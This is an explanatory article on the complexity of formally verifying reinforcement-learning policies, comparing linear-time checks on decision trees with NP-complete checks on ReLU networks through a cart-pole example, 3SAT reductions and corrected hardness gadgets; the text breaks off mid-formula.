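# Computational complexity of verifying decision trees versus ReLU neural networks

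## The question being checked and what makes it hard

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, a policy is a function that maps the state an agent observes to the action it takes. Most policies trained this way today are neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes interest in using them for autonomous driving and energy systems. It also describes an obstacle to deployment, which is that testing alone cannot rule out that a network will do something dangerous in a rare state.

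Other policies are decision trees, which put a state through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. Developers often train such a tree to imitate an expert policy. VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), fits a tree to states labelled with the actions of the expert, usually a neural network. It repeats this over several rounds and keeps the best tree.

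Formal verification means proving or refuting a stated property of a trained model for all inputs at once, rather than testing the model on a sample of them. Its difficulty depends heavily on the kind of model. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that verifies a single tree in time proportional to the tree's size. The same problem is NP-complete for models that combine many trees and for neural networks built from the common ReLU unit. Anyone choosing between a tree and a network therefore has reason to understand what NP-completeness does and does not imply.

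### The one-step check

The property at issue is a narrow one:

> Given a policy π, a region R of states and a forbidden action a, is there a state s in R with π(s) = a?

This is the one-step check, and a state that makes the answer "yes" is a violation. Marzari and colleagues call it step-wise verification and allow any set Y of unsafe outputs. A violation exists exactly when some input x in the region X has f(x) in Y. In their example, a robot steers by a distance sensor and can go forward, left or right. An obstacle stands directly ahead, so the forbidden action is "forward". The region contains every sensor reading within the noise tolerance of the nominal one. A designer can forbid several actions by running one check per action.

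Most uses involve one of two shapes of region, a box or a polytope. A box sets a lower and an upper limit on each input separately, so a box over d inputs takes 2d numbers to write down. It suits sensor tolerances, where each reading may be off by some fixed amount. A polytope is bounded by linear inequalities that may each involve several inputs, such as "speed plus twice the distance is at most 5". A box is a special case of a polytope.

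Robustness verification of classifiers is a closely related problem in which the region is a small neighbourhood of one input and the forbidden outputs are all labels except the correct one. Much of the theory about trees comes from research on robustness verification and also applies here.

The one-step check doesn't cover what happens after the action. A policy can pass it and still reach a bad state over a hundred steps. Checking for that is a separate and harder problem because it requires a model of the environment.

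### A running example

Picture a pole hinged to a cart. The state consists of the pole's angle θ, positive when the pole leans right, and its angular velocity ω, with both scaled to lie in [-1, 1]. The cart can push left or push right. The ideal rule is to push right exactly when θ + ω is positive, and left otherwise. The region to check is the box

> Q = [0.3, 0.6] × [-0.2, 0.2],

in which the pole leans clearly to the right and turns slowly. The forbidden action in Q is "push left".

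The ideal rule passes the check. Everywhere in Q, θ is at least 0.3 and ω is at least -0.2. Their sum is therefore smallest at the corner (0.3, -0.2), where it is 0.1, so the rule pushes right throughout Q. If Q also included angular velocities down to -0.4, the check would fail, because θ + ω is -0.1 at (0.3, -0.4) and the rule pushes left there.

In practice, the policy being checked is a trained tree or network, which approximates the ideal rule and can make mistakes. Suppose a learned policy agrees with the rule on all of Q except a square of side 0.001, where it pushes left. The square takes up one part in 120,000 of Q, so a tester who draws 100,000 random states from Q has about a 43% chance of missing it. The test would then give the same result as it would for a correct policy.

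### Four kinds of policy and how to measure their size

An axis-aligned tree compares one input feature with one threshold at each split. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, uses these trees, with an action at each leaf.

> Split: go left if sᵢ ≤ t, otherwise go right.  
> π(s) = the action at the one leaf whose box contains s.

The tests on the path from the root to a leaf together set a lower and an upper limit on each input, so the leaves divide the state space into boxes that do not overlap. The size of a tree is its number of leaves, n. A tree with only two-way splits has n - 1 splits, so counting all nodes instead of leaves would only about double the size.

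An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Its leaves are polytopes.

Each split sends a state s left if w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d ≤ t and right otherwise. The policy's output π(s) is the action at the one leaf whose polytope contains s.

The ideal rule for the pole is an oblique tree with a single split (θ + ω ≤ 0) and two leaves. An axis-aligned tree can only follow that diagonal boundary in steps.

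A tree ensemble consists of K trees that each return a score for every action, and it adds up the scores for each action. Random forests, which take a vote or an average, and boosted trees, which add up corrections, both fit this form.

> F(s) = T₁(s) + T₂(s) + … , summed over all K trees.  
> π(s) = the action with the highest score in F(s).

With only two actions, each tree needs to output only one number, and the ensemble compares the sum with a threshold. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses such a threshold, and one construction in its hardness proof builds the ensemble from stumps, which are trees with a single split. Size is measured by K and the total number of leaves in all the trees.

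A ReLU network passes the state through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Written for whole layers, with the maximum taken entry by entry:

A ReLU network computes hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for each hidden layer i, starting from h₀ = s. Its output π(s) is the action with the highest score in Wh + b, where h is the last hidden layer.

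The output layer does not take the maximum with zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention. A network's size is its number of ReLU units, m, and the number of layers sometimes matters too. For example, three ReLU units are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, because max(x, y) equals max(0, x - y) + max(0, y) - max(0, -y) (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*).

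For a given input, each unit is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. The list of these settings is the activation pattern. The ideal rule for the pole needs two units, max(0, θ + ω) as the score for "right" and max(0, -θ - ω) as the score for "left", with ties going to left. The first unit is on and the second is off throughout Q, so Q lies inside a single activation pattern. In larger networks, a region like Q seldom lies inside a single pattern, and with m units there are up to 2^m patterns to consider.

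Ties deserve a word. "The network chooses action a" means that a's score is at least as high as every other score, apart from the rule for ties. If the person doing the check counts a tie as a violation, the condition becomes a list of plain linear inequalities on the outputs, and any error is on the side of caution. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study this form of the problem: given linear inequalities on the inputs and on the outputs, is there a valid input whose output is valid too? ("Valid" here just means satisfying the inequalities. For a safety check, the "valid" outputs are the forbidden ones.)

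A model's size also includes the length of its numbers. In complexity theory, thresholds and weights are fractions written in binary, so a weight with a thousand digits makes the instance larger. Trained models fit this convention because they store their numbers with limited precision.

### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in time at most a fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square. Computer scientists roughly equate P with the problems that are practical to solve. By contrast, when an algorithm takes exponential time, adding one unit to the input can double the work.

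3SAT is the standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", such as (X₁ or X₂ or not X₃). With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, and a machine that tries a billion per second would need 13 days to test them all. With 60 variables it would need more than 36 years. Much faster methods exist, but none is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Checking a proposed assignment, however, takes only one pass over the clauses.

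NP is the class of problems for which every yes-answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can confirm in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is as hard as anything in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Proving that a problem is this hard involves translating instances of a known NP-complete problem, often 3SAT, into instances of the new one. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP-complete problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it.

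The one-step check is in NP. A violation is evidence for a "yes" answer, since anyone can run the policy on that state and check the resulting action. For networks, it takes a proof to show that whenever a violation exists, there is one with a polynomial-length description.

A safety engineer hopes the answer is "no", which is a claim about infinitely many states. Problems whose no-answers have short certificates form the class coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that a problem is coNP-complete exactly when its complement is NP-complete. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Sälzer and Lange look for an input with a given kind of output and call their problem NP-complete, while Froese, Grillo and Skutella require the outputs for all inputs to lie in a permitted set and call their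 problem coNP-hard. A fast algorithm for either problem would also solve the other if its answers were swapped.

A program that reports a violation can return the state where it occurs, so the user can check the violation without trusting the program. In general, a "no violation" answer has no comparably short proof unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. A complete verifier has to handle both cases, because given enough time it must always return either a violation or a correct "no violation".

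### Linear programs and the number of inputs

Linear programming is the task of minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, subject to linear inequalities. For example, finding the smallest value of θ + ω on Q is a linear program with the answer 0.1. Linear programs are in P even with very many variables and inequalities, and verifiers use them as a basic tool. Bollig observes that if a network has only weighted sums and no ReLU units, searching for an input with a forbidden output reduces to a linear program and takes polynomial time. The difficulty comes from ReLU units switching between on and off.

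A problem that is hard in general might still be easy when some part of it is small, and control policies often have few inputs. Parameterized complexity theory distinguishes running times that grow like 2^d × N from those that grow like N^d, where d is the number of inputs and N is the size of the instance. Both are polynomial in N for any fixed d, but with N = 1,000 and d = 6 the first comes to 64,000 steps and the second to 10¹⁸. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if, as in the first case, d affects only a factor multiplying a fixed power of N.

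W[1]-hardness is evidence that the exponent of N has to grow with the parameter. It is proved by translating a known hard problem into the new one, typically the problem of finding k points in a network of links that are all linked to one another. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, gives a more precise bound. It states that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables, which implies that the exponent for the linked-points problem must grow in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness in the number of inputs d for checks on ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so a small d helps with networks, but the exponent of N probably still grows with d.

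### What a worst-case result leaves open

All of these classes describe how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the given model.

Verifying a decision tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, which is fast only if the tree is small. A full tree of depth 30 has more than a billion leaves, and a linear-time algorithm has to work through all of them if the region being checked touches them all. The complexity of the check doesn't determine whether a tree can match a given network without growing that large.

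Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. It does not mean that all instances, or even most, take exponential time. The two-unit network for the pole is an easy instance because Q lies within one activation pattern, so a single linear program is enough to check it. Many larger networks are easy for similar reasons.

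Verifying ReLU networks exactly remains hard even when random noise disrupts the precise alignments of weights that training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers an adversary who picks a network with one hidden layer and weights between -1 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, then shifts every weight. No verifier that is always correct has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which few believe.

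An adversary still chooses the starting point, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Networks are not trained to defeat a verifier, and their difficulty has to be measured. The verification competitions that Soltanalian cites show steady progress in the algorithms and large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

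## Checking a single decision tree

An axis-aligned tree assigns the same action to every state in a leaf's box, so a region with infinitely many states can be checked by examining a finite number of leaves. The tree assigns the forbidden action somewhere in the region exactly when the region overlaps the box of a leaf with that action. The check computes the boxes of these leaves and tests whether any of them overlaps the region.

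### The leaf-box algorithm

Chen and colleagues write each box as one interval (l, r] per input, which leaves out the lower limit and includes the upper one. This matches a split that sends a state left when the input is at most the threshold, because a state exactly on the threshold then belongs to the left child. Let the region be [a, b] in each input. The procedure is:

1. Start at the root with a box whose intervals all run from -∞ to ∞.
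2. At a split "input t ≤ η", give both children a copy of the box and change only the interval of input t. It becomes (l, min(r, η)] for the left child and (max(l, η), r] for the right child.
3. At a leaf with the forbidden action, compare the leaf's box with the region. They overlap if a ≤ r and b > l for every input.
4. If they overlap, return a state from the overlap as the violation. If the pass over the tree ends without an overlap, answer "no violation".

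Step 3 can handle each input separately because the inputs of a box vary independently. If the intervals overlap in every input, choosing a value from each overlap gives a state that lies in both boxes. The smaller of b and r is always in the overlap.

A tree with n leaves has 2n - 1 nodes. Copying a box and comparing it with the region each take d steps, where d is the number of inputs, so the whole check takes O(nd) time. The number of inputs is only a factor in this bound, whereas for ReLU networks it probably has to appear in the exponent.

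Chen and colleagues also give an O(n) version. It keeps a single box in memory, changing one interval as it goes down a branch and restoring the old limit as it comes back up, so each node takes a fixed number of steps. For the one-step check, this box can start as the region itself. The program skips any subtree where a split leaves an interval empty, so it reaches only leaves that the region touches. Checking a small region in a large tree therefore takes far fewer than n steps. If the region touches M leaves of a tree of depth D, the program does work at no more than M(D + 1) nodes, plus the empty branches it discards beside them.

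The same pass can return every piece of the region with its action. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the first stage of a multi-step check. It cuts the region along the leaf boxes into at most n parts, then moves each part forward under its own action.

### The running example

In the pole example, "push left" is forbidden in the region Q = [0.3, 0.6] × [-0.2, 0.2]. Suppose training produces a four-leaf tree that first splits at ω = 0. In the lower half, the tree pushes left if θ ≤ 0.5, and in the upper half, if θ ≤ -0.5.

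| Leaf | θ | ω | Action | Overlap with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 0.5 | at most 0 | left | θ from 0.3 to 0.5, ω from -0.2 to 0 |
| B | above 0.5 | at most 0 | right | not relevant |
| C | at most -0.5 | above 0 | left | none, since θ is at least 0.3 in Q |
| D | above -0.5 | above 0 | right | not relevant |

Leaf A overlaps Q, so the tree fails. One violation is (0.4, -0.1), where the tree pushes left but the ideal rule pushes right because θ + ω is 0.3. The tree makes this error because it approximates the diagonal boundary with only two steps.

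A finer tree has eight leaves. It cuts ω into four equal bands and, from the lowest band to the highest, pushes left if θ is at most 0.75, 0.25, -0.25 or -0.75. Four of its leaves push left, and each one misses Q in at least one input:

| Band of ω | Pushes left if | Input that separates the leaf from Q |
|---|---|---|
| up to -0.5 | θ ≤ 0.75 | ω, which is at least -0.2 in Q |
| -0.5 to 0 | θ ≤ 0.25 | θ, which is at least 0.3 in Q |
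| 0 to 0.5 | θ ≤ -0.25 | θ |
| above 0.5 | θ ≤ -0.75 | θ, and also ω |

This tree passes. The table also proves this, because it lists every forbidden leaf with one input variable that separates it from the region, and anyone can check it without rerunning the program. A "no violation" answer for a single tree therefore always has a short certificate, which is not true in general for a network.

The check tests only whether a policy meets the stated requirement, so a tree can pass without matching the ideal rule. For example, if Q is extended down to ω = -0.4, the ideal rule fails, but the eight-leaf tree still passes because it pushes right in the added band whenever θ is above 0.25.

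### The smallest change that alters the action

An engineer who doesn't yet know the sensor tolerance can ask how far a state must move before the tree acts differently. This distance is the robustness radius. Chen and colleagues compute it from the leaf boxes. For a state s and a leaf with interval (l, r] in input t, the change needed in that input is:

> 0 if l < s_t ≤ r  
> s_t - r if s_t > r  
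> l - s_t if s_t ≤ l

The distance to a leaf is the largest of these changes over all inputs, because a sensor error may affect all the inputs at once. The radius r* is the smallest distance to any leaf whose action differs from the action at s. The distance to one forbidden action is the smallest distance to any leaf with that action.

In the four-leaf tree, the state (0.7, 0.1) lies in leaf D, and the tree pushes right. Reaching leaf A takes a change of 0.2 in θ and 0.1 in ω, so its distance is 0.2. Reaching leaf C takes a change of 1.2 in θ, so the radius is 0.2. The ideal rule's radius at the same state is 0.4, twice the coarse tree's, because both inputs must fall by 0.4 before their sum drops to zero.

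The O(n) version finds the radius in the same single pass. It tracks p, the largest change needed so far on the current path. At (0.7, 0.1), p becomes 0.1 on entering the lower half and 0.2 on entering leaf A. At a leaf with a different action, the program sets its best value p* to p if p is smaller. Implementations of the paper's pseudocode should start p* at infinity, because the printed starting value of 0 would give every state a radius of 0.

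When inputs have different units, such as metres and radians, a single number for all of them means little unless each change is divided by the tolerance of its sensor. A result above 1 then means that no error within tolerance can alter the action.

Chen and colleagues point out that the region can be any box, so the same method works for other questions. We can find out whether a broken sensor could change the tree's action by letting that sensor's input take any possible value and holding the others fixed. At (0.7, 0.1), the four-leaf tree pushes right whatever the value of ω, so a failed velocity sensor would not change its action in that state. A failed angle sensor could, because the tree pushes left when θ reads -0.5 or less.

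Distance can also be the number of inputs that change, rather than the size of the changes. By this measure leaf C is the nearest to (0.7, 0.1), because reaching it requires changing only one input, while reaching leaf A requires changing two. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that, when each input is either 0 or 1, finding the smallest number of changes takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

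### What depth does

The check takes time proportional to the number of leaves, which can double with each extra level, up to 2^D for a tree of depth D. The times below assume a program that processes ten million nodes per second and a region that touches every leaf.

| Depth | Leaves | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 6 microseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 0.2 seconds |
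| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2,147,483,647 | 3.6 minutes |

Even at depth 30 the checking time is manageable, and memory is likely to run out first because the tree takes up 34 gigabytes at 16 bytes per node. This growth differs from the exponential time of a hard problem because a tree that takes long to check must already be large, whereas a network with 100 units fits in a small file and may still take exponentially long to check.

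Depth alone is also a poor guide to a tree's size. A lopsided tree of depth 30 can have as few as 31 leaves, and a tree fitted to N samples has at most N leaves, since each leaf needs at least one sample. The Pong policy in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* has 769 nodes and therefore 385 leaves, although the experiment allowed depths of up to 16, and a full tree of that depth would have 65,536 leaves. This example does not show how many leaves a harder task would need.

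### Why shared subtrees are dangerous

Large trees often contain the same subtree several times. Storing that subtree once and letting several branches lead to it turns the tree into a decision diagram, which can be much smaller but can also lose the guarantee of a fast check.

In a tree, only one path leads to each node, so each node has one box. A shared node has a separate box for every path that leads to it, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram. Some of those paths may also require contradictory conditions, such as "θ ≤ 0" at one node and "θ > 0" at a later one. No state can follow such a path, so finding a path to a forbidden leaf no longer proves that a violation exists.

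Letting branches of a decision tree share subtrees can make the check NP-complete, as a reduction from 3SAT shows. Each clause becomes a chain of three tests, one for each literal. A true literal leads to the next clause's chain, and a false one leads to the next test in the same chain. If all three literals are false, the path ends at a leaf with a permitted action. Satisfying the last clause leads to the forbidden leaf. A state reaches that leaf exactly when it satisfies every clause, so the one-step check on this diagram solves 3SAT. With 20 clauses, the diagram has only 60 tests and two leaves, while the equivalent tree would have up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths to the forbidden action.

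Checking can become hard when a path tests the same input twice. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares many ways of representing logical formulas. Diagrams in which no path repeats a variable allow polynomial-time checks, while unrestricted diagrams don't unless P = NP. Without repeats, no path can place contradictory conditions on a variable, so the program only has to follow the branches that the region allows and check whether any of them reaches a forbidden leaf.

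Ordinary axis-aligned trees often test an input several times on one path to narrow its range. These repeated tests don't make the tree hard to check, but because of them, merging equal subtrees can easily produce a diagram that is hard to check. Checking the tree before merging avoids this problem.

In a diagram without repeats, checking that the values of certain inputs determine the action, whatever the other inputs are, takes polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set of inputs is NP-complete even for these diagrams.

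### How much of the region violates

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a violation in one corner of the region from a violation in most of it. For a tree, the exact share of the region in violation is easy to compute. The leaf boxes do not overlap, so the violating part is a set of separate boxes, and the share is their total volume divided by the volume of the region.

In the running example, only leaf A contributes. Its overlap with Q is 0.2 by 0.2, an area of 0.04, and Q has an area of 0.12, so the four-leaf tree violates the requirement on exactly one third of Q. The same sum would also detect the tiny violating square that random testing can easily miss, and give its exact area.

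A program can also compute the share from the leaves upwards:

> share(node) = q × share(left child) + (1 - q) × share(right child)

Here q is the fraction of the node's current interval that goes left, and a leaf has share 1 if its action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. For Q, the root sends half of the region each way. Two thirds of the lower half end in leaf A, and nothing in the upper half ends in leaf C, so the share is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0 = ⅓. *Model Counting of Query Expressions* (2013) uses the same rule for diagrams that test each variable at most once per path, also in time linear in the size of the diagram.

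This share is a probability only if states are spread evenly over the region. If the inputs are independent but each has its own distribution, the rule still works with q as the probability of going left. If the inputs depend on one another, as a moving pole's angle and angular velocity do, the share measures volume, not how often the policy will make the mistake.

For networks, the exact share of violating inputs is generally infeasible to compute. Marzari and colleagues report that computing the exact set of violating inputs is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Barceló and colleagues prove a similar result for 0/1 inputs, where counting is #P-complete even if the model only compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. An oblique split makes the same kind of comparison, so one such split in a tree can be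 enough to make exact counting hard.

### Linear functions at the leaves and other regions

Some trees output a number, such as a force, which each leaf computes as a weighted sum of the inputs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* trains a three-node tree of this kind to balance a pole. The forbidden outputs might then be all forces beyond a certain limit.

The leaf-box algorithm needs one extra step, which is to minimize the leaf's weighted sum over its box. The minimum is at the corner that takes the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight. For example, suppose a leaf contains the part of Q with ω ≤ 0 and outputs the force θ + 2ω, where a negative force pushes left. The minimum is at (0.3, -0.2) and equals -0.1, so the leaf has a violation. The algorithm evaluates only one of each box's 2^d corners,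 so the check still takes time O(nd).

When the region is a polytope, the verifier solves one linear program per leaf to check whether any point satisfies both the region's inequalities and the leaf's limits, because comparing intervals is no longer enough to determine whether they overlap. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses a linear program per leaf to compute the robustness radius. For an axis-aligned tree, the formula above gives the same result by subtraction, but the linear programs also work for polytopes. The total time remains polynomial.

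One requirement is that the pole's policy push right whenever θ + ω is at least 0.6. The four-leaf tree passes because θ + ω is at most 0.5 in both of its left-pushing leaves. The eight-leaf tree also passes, since the maximum is 0.25 in each of its four left-pushing leaves. Replacing the polytope where θ + ω ≥ 0.6 with the smallest box around it, [-0.4, 1] in both inputs, would cause a false alarm, because that box overlaps leaf A, which pushes left.

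### How a check can go wrong

A common mistake is to mishandle states that lie exactly on a threshold. Suppose the region starts at θ = 0.5 and the tree sends θ ≤ 0.5 to a forbidden leaf. The state with θ = 0.5 is a violation, but a program that tests a < r instead of a ≤ r misses it. scikit-learn sends ties to the left, whereas XGBoost sends them to the right, so the check has to use the convention of the library that runs the policy.

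The robustness radius has the same subtlety. At (0.7, 0.1), a change of exactly 0.2 reaches leaf A, because leaf A includes the threshold 0.5. At (-0.6, 0.1), the four-leaf tree pushes left and the formula gives a radius of 0.1. But a change of exactly 0.1 leads to θ = -0.5, where the tree still pushes left, so only a larger change alters the action.

Thresholds also matter when someone repairs a tree. Two new splits in leaf A, one on θ and one on ω, can make the tree push right inside Q. If the new θ split is "θ ≤ 0.3, push left", the tree still violates the property on the edge of Q at θ = 0.3, although that edge has zero area. Splitting at θ = 0.29 and ω = -0.21 removes the violation and gives a tree with six leaves. The action changes only in the region the new splits cut off, so earlier results for all other states still hold. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*,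 the verifier found a state from which a tree playing a simplified Pong would eventually lose. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed this, and a second run of the verifier confirmed the repair.

Rounding can also make the check and the policy disagree. Stored as a 32-bit number, 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015, which is larger than its 64-bit version. At a threshold of 0.1, a program that checks a state value of 0.1 in 64 bits sends it left, while a policy that first converts its inputs to 32 bits sends it right. König and colleagues round every limit outwards, which makes the region slightly too large, so a "safe" result is still a proof. They still found small differences between pruned and unpruned trees that represent the same policy, because rounding near the splits depends on the tree's layout.

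The region may not match the states that occur in operation. A box bounds each input separately, so a box over a robot's many distance readings includes combinations that no real room could produce. A violation at such a state is a correct result about the policy as a function, but it will never happen. The designer can exclude some of these states with extra linear inequalities, which requires solving one linear program per leaf. Leaving out states that the system does reach is more serious, because the check can correctly find no violation in the region while the policy can still choose the forbidden action outside it.

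## Why checking a ReLU network is NP-complete

A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces, as a tree does. Within each piece, the activation pattern is constant and the network is a linear function. But while a tree has an explicit leaf for each piece, a network's pieces are only implicit in its weights, and a network with m ReLU units and at least m inputs can have 2^m of them.

The proof that the one-step check on ReLU networks is NP-complete has two parts. The first shows that every violation has a short certificate, and the second reduces 3SAT to the check. Both state the check as two lists of linear inequalities, one defining the input region and the other defining the outputs that correspond to the forbidden action.

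### The activation pattern as a certificate

Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early complete verifier. They argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess a violating input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, didn't doubt the result but found a gap in this argument. Running the network takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the length of the input, but the input consists of real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits they need. If every violating input had exponentially many digits, writing one down would take exponential time.

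They closed the gap by guessing the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. Bollig writes a unit with weighted sum z and output y as a choice between two linear cases:

> either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z.

The pattern makes this choice for every unit, and what remains is a linear program:

1. Introduce a variable for each input, each unit's output and each output of the network.
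2. For each unit that the pattern marks "on", require z ≥ 0 and y = z. For each unit marked "off", require z ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. Add the equations of the output layer and the two lists of inequalities.
4. Solve the linear program.

Every constraint is linear because the weights are fixed, and the program's size is proportional to the network's. Any solution contains a violating input. Conversely, every violating input produces some pattern of on and off units, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution.

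The ideal rule for the pole fails when the region Q extends down to ω = -0.4. Its network has units a = max(0, θ + ω) and b = max(0, -θ - ω), and it pushes left if b ≥ a. The certificate of this failure is the activation pattern "a off, b on", for which the linear program has the solution θ = 0.3, ω = -0.4, a = 0, b = 0.1. For the original Q, the linear program has no solution under any of the four patterns, because each pattern requires θ + ω ≤ 0 and θ + ω is at least 0.1 in Q.

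The pattern argument also shows that the original certificate can be made to work. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose numbers are only polynomially long. So whenever a violation exists, a short one exists, and Katz and colleagues could have guessed that one.

If the policy breaks ties against the forbidden action, it chooses that action only when the action scores strictly higher than all the others. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that the problem stays NP-complete when all the inequalities are strict.

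An algorithm can try every pattern instead of guessing, which means solving 2^m linear programs for m ReLU units. That is 1,024 linear programs for 10 units, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the check takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound. The number of linear programs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a policy with 1,000 inputs and 10 ReLU units is easy to check.

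### Turning a formula into a network

The reduction from 3SAT gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of units, called gadgets, imitate the logic:

> NOT: 1 - x  
> OR: 1 - max(0, 1 - x₁ - x₂ - x₃)  
> AND: y = the sum of all the OR outputs

If all three inputs of an OR gadget are 0, its output is 1 - 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the maximum is 0 and the output is 1. With k clauses, y equals k exactly when every clause is true, so the output condition is y = k. Take this formula with three clauses:

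> (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃)

| Input | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first input satisfies the formula and the second one doesn't. The third input is not an assignment, but it also gives y = 3. The same happens with every formula, because each literal has the value ½, so the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5 and the OR gadget outputs 1. For example, the formula made of all eight possible clauses over three variables is unsatisfiable, because each assignment makes one of them false, but the input (½, ½, ½) still gives y = 8. Unless something forces the inputs to be 0 or 1, the network has a violation for every formula, so the check can't determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

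Linear inequalities on the inputs can't restrict each input to 0 or 1. If 0 and 1 both satisfy a linear inequality, so does every number between them. The network itself therefore has to detect fractional inputs.

### The gadget that failed and its repair

Katz and colleagues gave each input x an extra output

> z = max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small constant. They required 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ z ≤ ε, which was supposed to hold only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as a counterexample. Both terms are then zero, so z = 0, which is within the permitted range. In fact every x from 0 to 1 gives a z between 0 and ε, so the condition excludes nothing, and the input (½, ½, ½) still passes for an unsatisfiable formula.

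They also found a flaw in another proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), which treats every negative number as "false". This fails once the network adds numbers. For example, -3 and -1 both count as false, but adding 2 to each gives -1 and 1, and only -1 counts as false.

The repaired gadget is

> z = max(0, ½ - x) + max(0, x - ½) - ½, with the requirement z = 0.

If x is below ½, the second maximum is 0 and z = -x, which is zero only at x = 0. If x is ½ or more, the first maximum is 0 and z = x - 1, which is zero only at x = 1. No other real number passes, so the inputs need no limits at all. With ε = 0.01, the two gadgets compare as follows:

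| x | Original z | Passes? | Repaired z | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0 | yes | -0.02 | no |
| 0.5 | 0 | yes | -0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0.01 | yes | 0 | yes |

Setting ε = ½ in the original gadget's formula gives the repaired one, apart from the constant -½. The original z equals ε only at 0 and 1, so requiring z = ε, instead of accepting a range of outputs, would have worked. Katz and colleagues fixed this part of their proof in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper.

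For a formula with d variables and k clauses, the complete network has d inputs and 2d + k ReLU units, so the example needs nine units. The output conditions are z = 0 for each of the d inputs and y = k. An input meets these conditions exactly when it consists of zeros and ones and makes every clause true. Building the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time check for ReLU networks would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

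### Hardness in very small networks

This network has several layers and many outputs, so the difficulty might seem to depend on its structure. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. Their network computes

> y = Σ over variables of [max(0, ½ - xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ - ½)] - Σ over clauses of max(0, 1 - sum of the clause's literals)

on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most d/2 and reaches it only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if each clause's literals add up to at least 1. So y never exceeds d/2, and it equals d/2 only at a satisfying assignment. In the example, y is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0), 0.5 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (½, ½, ½).

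This is a one-step check in the strict sense. Suppose a policy has two actions, and the forbidden one has score y while the permitted one always has score d/2. If ties count as violations, the policy has a violation in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

One objection is that these violations are isolated points, which matter only in exact arithmetic. A construction in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, avoids this problem. It doesn't force the inputs to be 0 or 1, but makes fractional inputs count for less. The literal X has the value

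> 2 max(0, x - ½) - 2 max(0, x - 1),

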